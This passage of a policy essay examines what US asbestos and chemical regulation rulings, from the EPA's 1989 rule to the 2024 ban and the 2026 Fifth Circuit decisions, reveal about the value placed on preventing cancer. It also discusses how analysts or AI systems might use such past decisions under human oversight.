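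Congress rewrote the act in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. The EPA finished its first asbestos evaluation under the new law in December 2020, and in March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that US industry still used. Some of the bans had long deadlines.

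The new rule covered the asbestos diaphragms that some chemical plants use to make chlorine. In 1989 the EPA had left these on sale because it estimated that a ban would cost more than $10 billion per cancer case avoided. Any function fitted to the 1989 rulings would have predicted that the diaphragms would stay on sale.

In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA told the Fifth Circuit that parts of the ban might go further than necessary and that it planned to reconsider them. The rewrite would have taken about 30 months, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025). The following month, after an outcry from opponents of asbestos, the EPA dropped the plan, promised to defend the ban, and complained that the previous administration had done too little to protect workers in the chemical industry. An analyst inferring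 the agency's values from its court filings would have reached opposite conclusions a month apart.

On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenges to the 2024 rule. The trade associations, unions and health groups that brought them had not produced evidence in time that the rule harmed them or their members. The ban remains in force, but the judges did not consider whether the EPA had acted lawfully or weighed the risks properly.

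Another panel of the same court had already struck down a similar rule, the EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride, on September 15, 2026. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026) reports that the judges required the agency to assess each use separately, to account for protective equipment where workers commonly wear it, and to consider benefits, economic consequences and feasible alternatives. The asbestos panel declined to discuss what that ruling means for other chemicals.

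### Whose values the rulings show

If we read each body's action as a simple choice for or against a ban, and use the EPA's estimates from 1989 throughout, we get wildly different values for preventing a cancer case:

| Body | Action | Value on a naive reading |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1989 | Banned some products and left others on sale | About $49 million |
| Fifth Circuit, 1991 | Struck down bans that included replacement drum brake linings | At most about $100,000 |
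| EPA, 2024 | Banned asbestos diaphragms | At least $10.8 billion |

The court's figure is plainly wrong as a measure of what the judges valued. They wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold the ban on brake parts if the only dispute had been over its costs and the lives saved. They were troubled that the EPA hadn't studied whether cars with other brakes would crash more often. The 2024 figure is also wrong, because the law had changed and the cost estimates were 35 years old. Nobody could have discovered either mistake from the decisions alone.

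Starr's method would have given a similar result to a naive reading of the court's decision. Asbestos brake linings remained legal for more than three decades after the 1991 ruling, so an analyst could conclude that Americans had accepted the risk, even though most of them had never heard of the case.

The table leaves out Congress, which decided what the other two could consider but didn't rule on any product itself. US environmental laws range from banning any consideration of costs to requiring that costs be weighed against benefits. In *Cass Sunstein’s Cost-Benefit Lite*, Sinden (2004) argues that the wording of the particular law often explains court rulings that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein took as signs of a general preference for cost-benefit analysis. The 1987 vinyl chloride ruling similarly affected the EPA's decisions about air pollution.

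A change in the law can therefore make an inferred weight obsolete, even if the analyst estimated it correctly. In 1996 Congress barred the use of cost-benefit analysis to set limits on pesticide residues in food and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. An AI system that set those limits today using the $60,000 implied by the EPA's earlier pesticide decisions would be applying a trade-off that Congress has forbidden.

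An agency's methods can also change while the law stays the same. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) reports that in 2020 the EPA assessed 53 uses of methylene chloride separately and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk. After a change of president, the EPA scrapped that assessment, judged the chemical as a whole, and stopped assuming that workers wore protective equipment. An analyst who pooled decisions from both periods could easily mistake the change in method for a new concern about workers.

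Whose values matter depends on the analyst's goal. A legislator who wants to know how the EPA used its powers in 1989 needs the first row of the table, even though a court struck down most of the bans. A company that wants to know which bans will last needs to study the judges. A system that will act on the agency's behalf has to start from current law, and can use old rulings only where that law still allows the trade-off they reflect.

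### Using past decisions without obeying them

The least controversial use is the audit, since the auditor doesn't have to assume the officials were right. In a useful audit of the asbestos rule, the auditor would have shown officials that nine of their bans accounted for 92% of the cost and 8% of the benefit, and asked them to defend those nine. They might have had good answers. If they had defended the bans in 1989, they could also have answered some of the court's objections before the case began.

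A more ambitious proposal uses past decisions to set outer limits. A system could recommend a ban on its own only if the ban cost less than $5 million per cancer case, and would refer more expensive bans to officials. The EPA banned every asbestos product for which a ban cost less than that, the wage studies support the figure, and the judges objected only to much higher costs. The limit would have covered the 12 bans that made up most of the benefit. But about 181 of the 185 cases those bans would have prevented came from brake parts, where the court was worried about crashes. The limit doesn't account for harms left out of the calculation, so officials would still have to look for them before letting the system act.

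Past decisions can also be one input alongside surveys and public deliberation. Officials could start with the range of values implied by comparable rulings under current law, then consider what the public says it wants and hear from the people who would bear the costs and risks. They could go outside that range, but they would have to explain why, as a court does when it departs from precedent. This would keep some of the consistency that makes past decisions worth following and give people a way to challenge them.

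Any figure used in such a discussion may carry more authority than it deserves. Sinden gives the example of an EPA rule on arsenic in drinking water, whose annual benefits reasonable analysts could estimate at anywhere from $13 million to $3.4 billion. She worries that a single number hides the value judgements behind it and gives an advantage to whoever can hire the best economist. Inferred values are even harder for an outsider to challenge, because they depend on a choice model as well as on the estimates of costs and benefits. For US chemical regulation, officials would also have few rulings under the 2016 law to start from, and the Fifth Circuit has already thrown out one of the most important. For now, they would therefore have to rely mostly on the surveys and the discussion.
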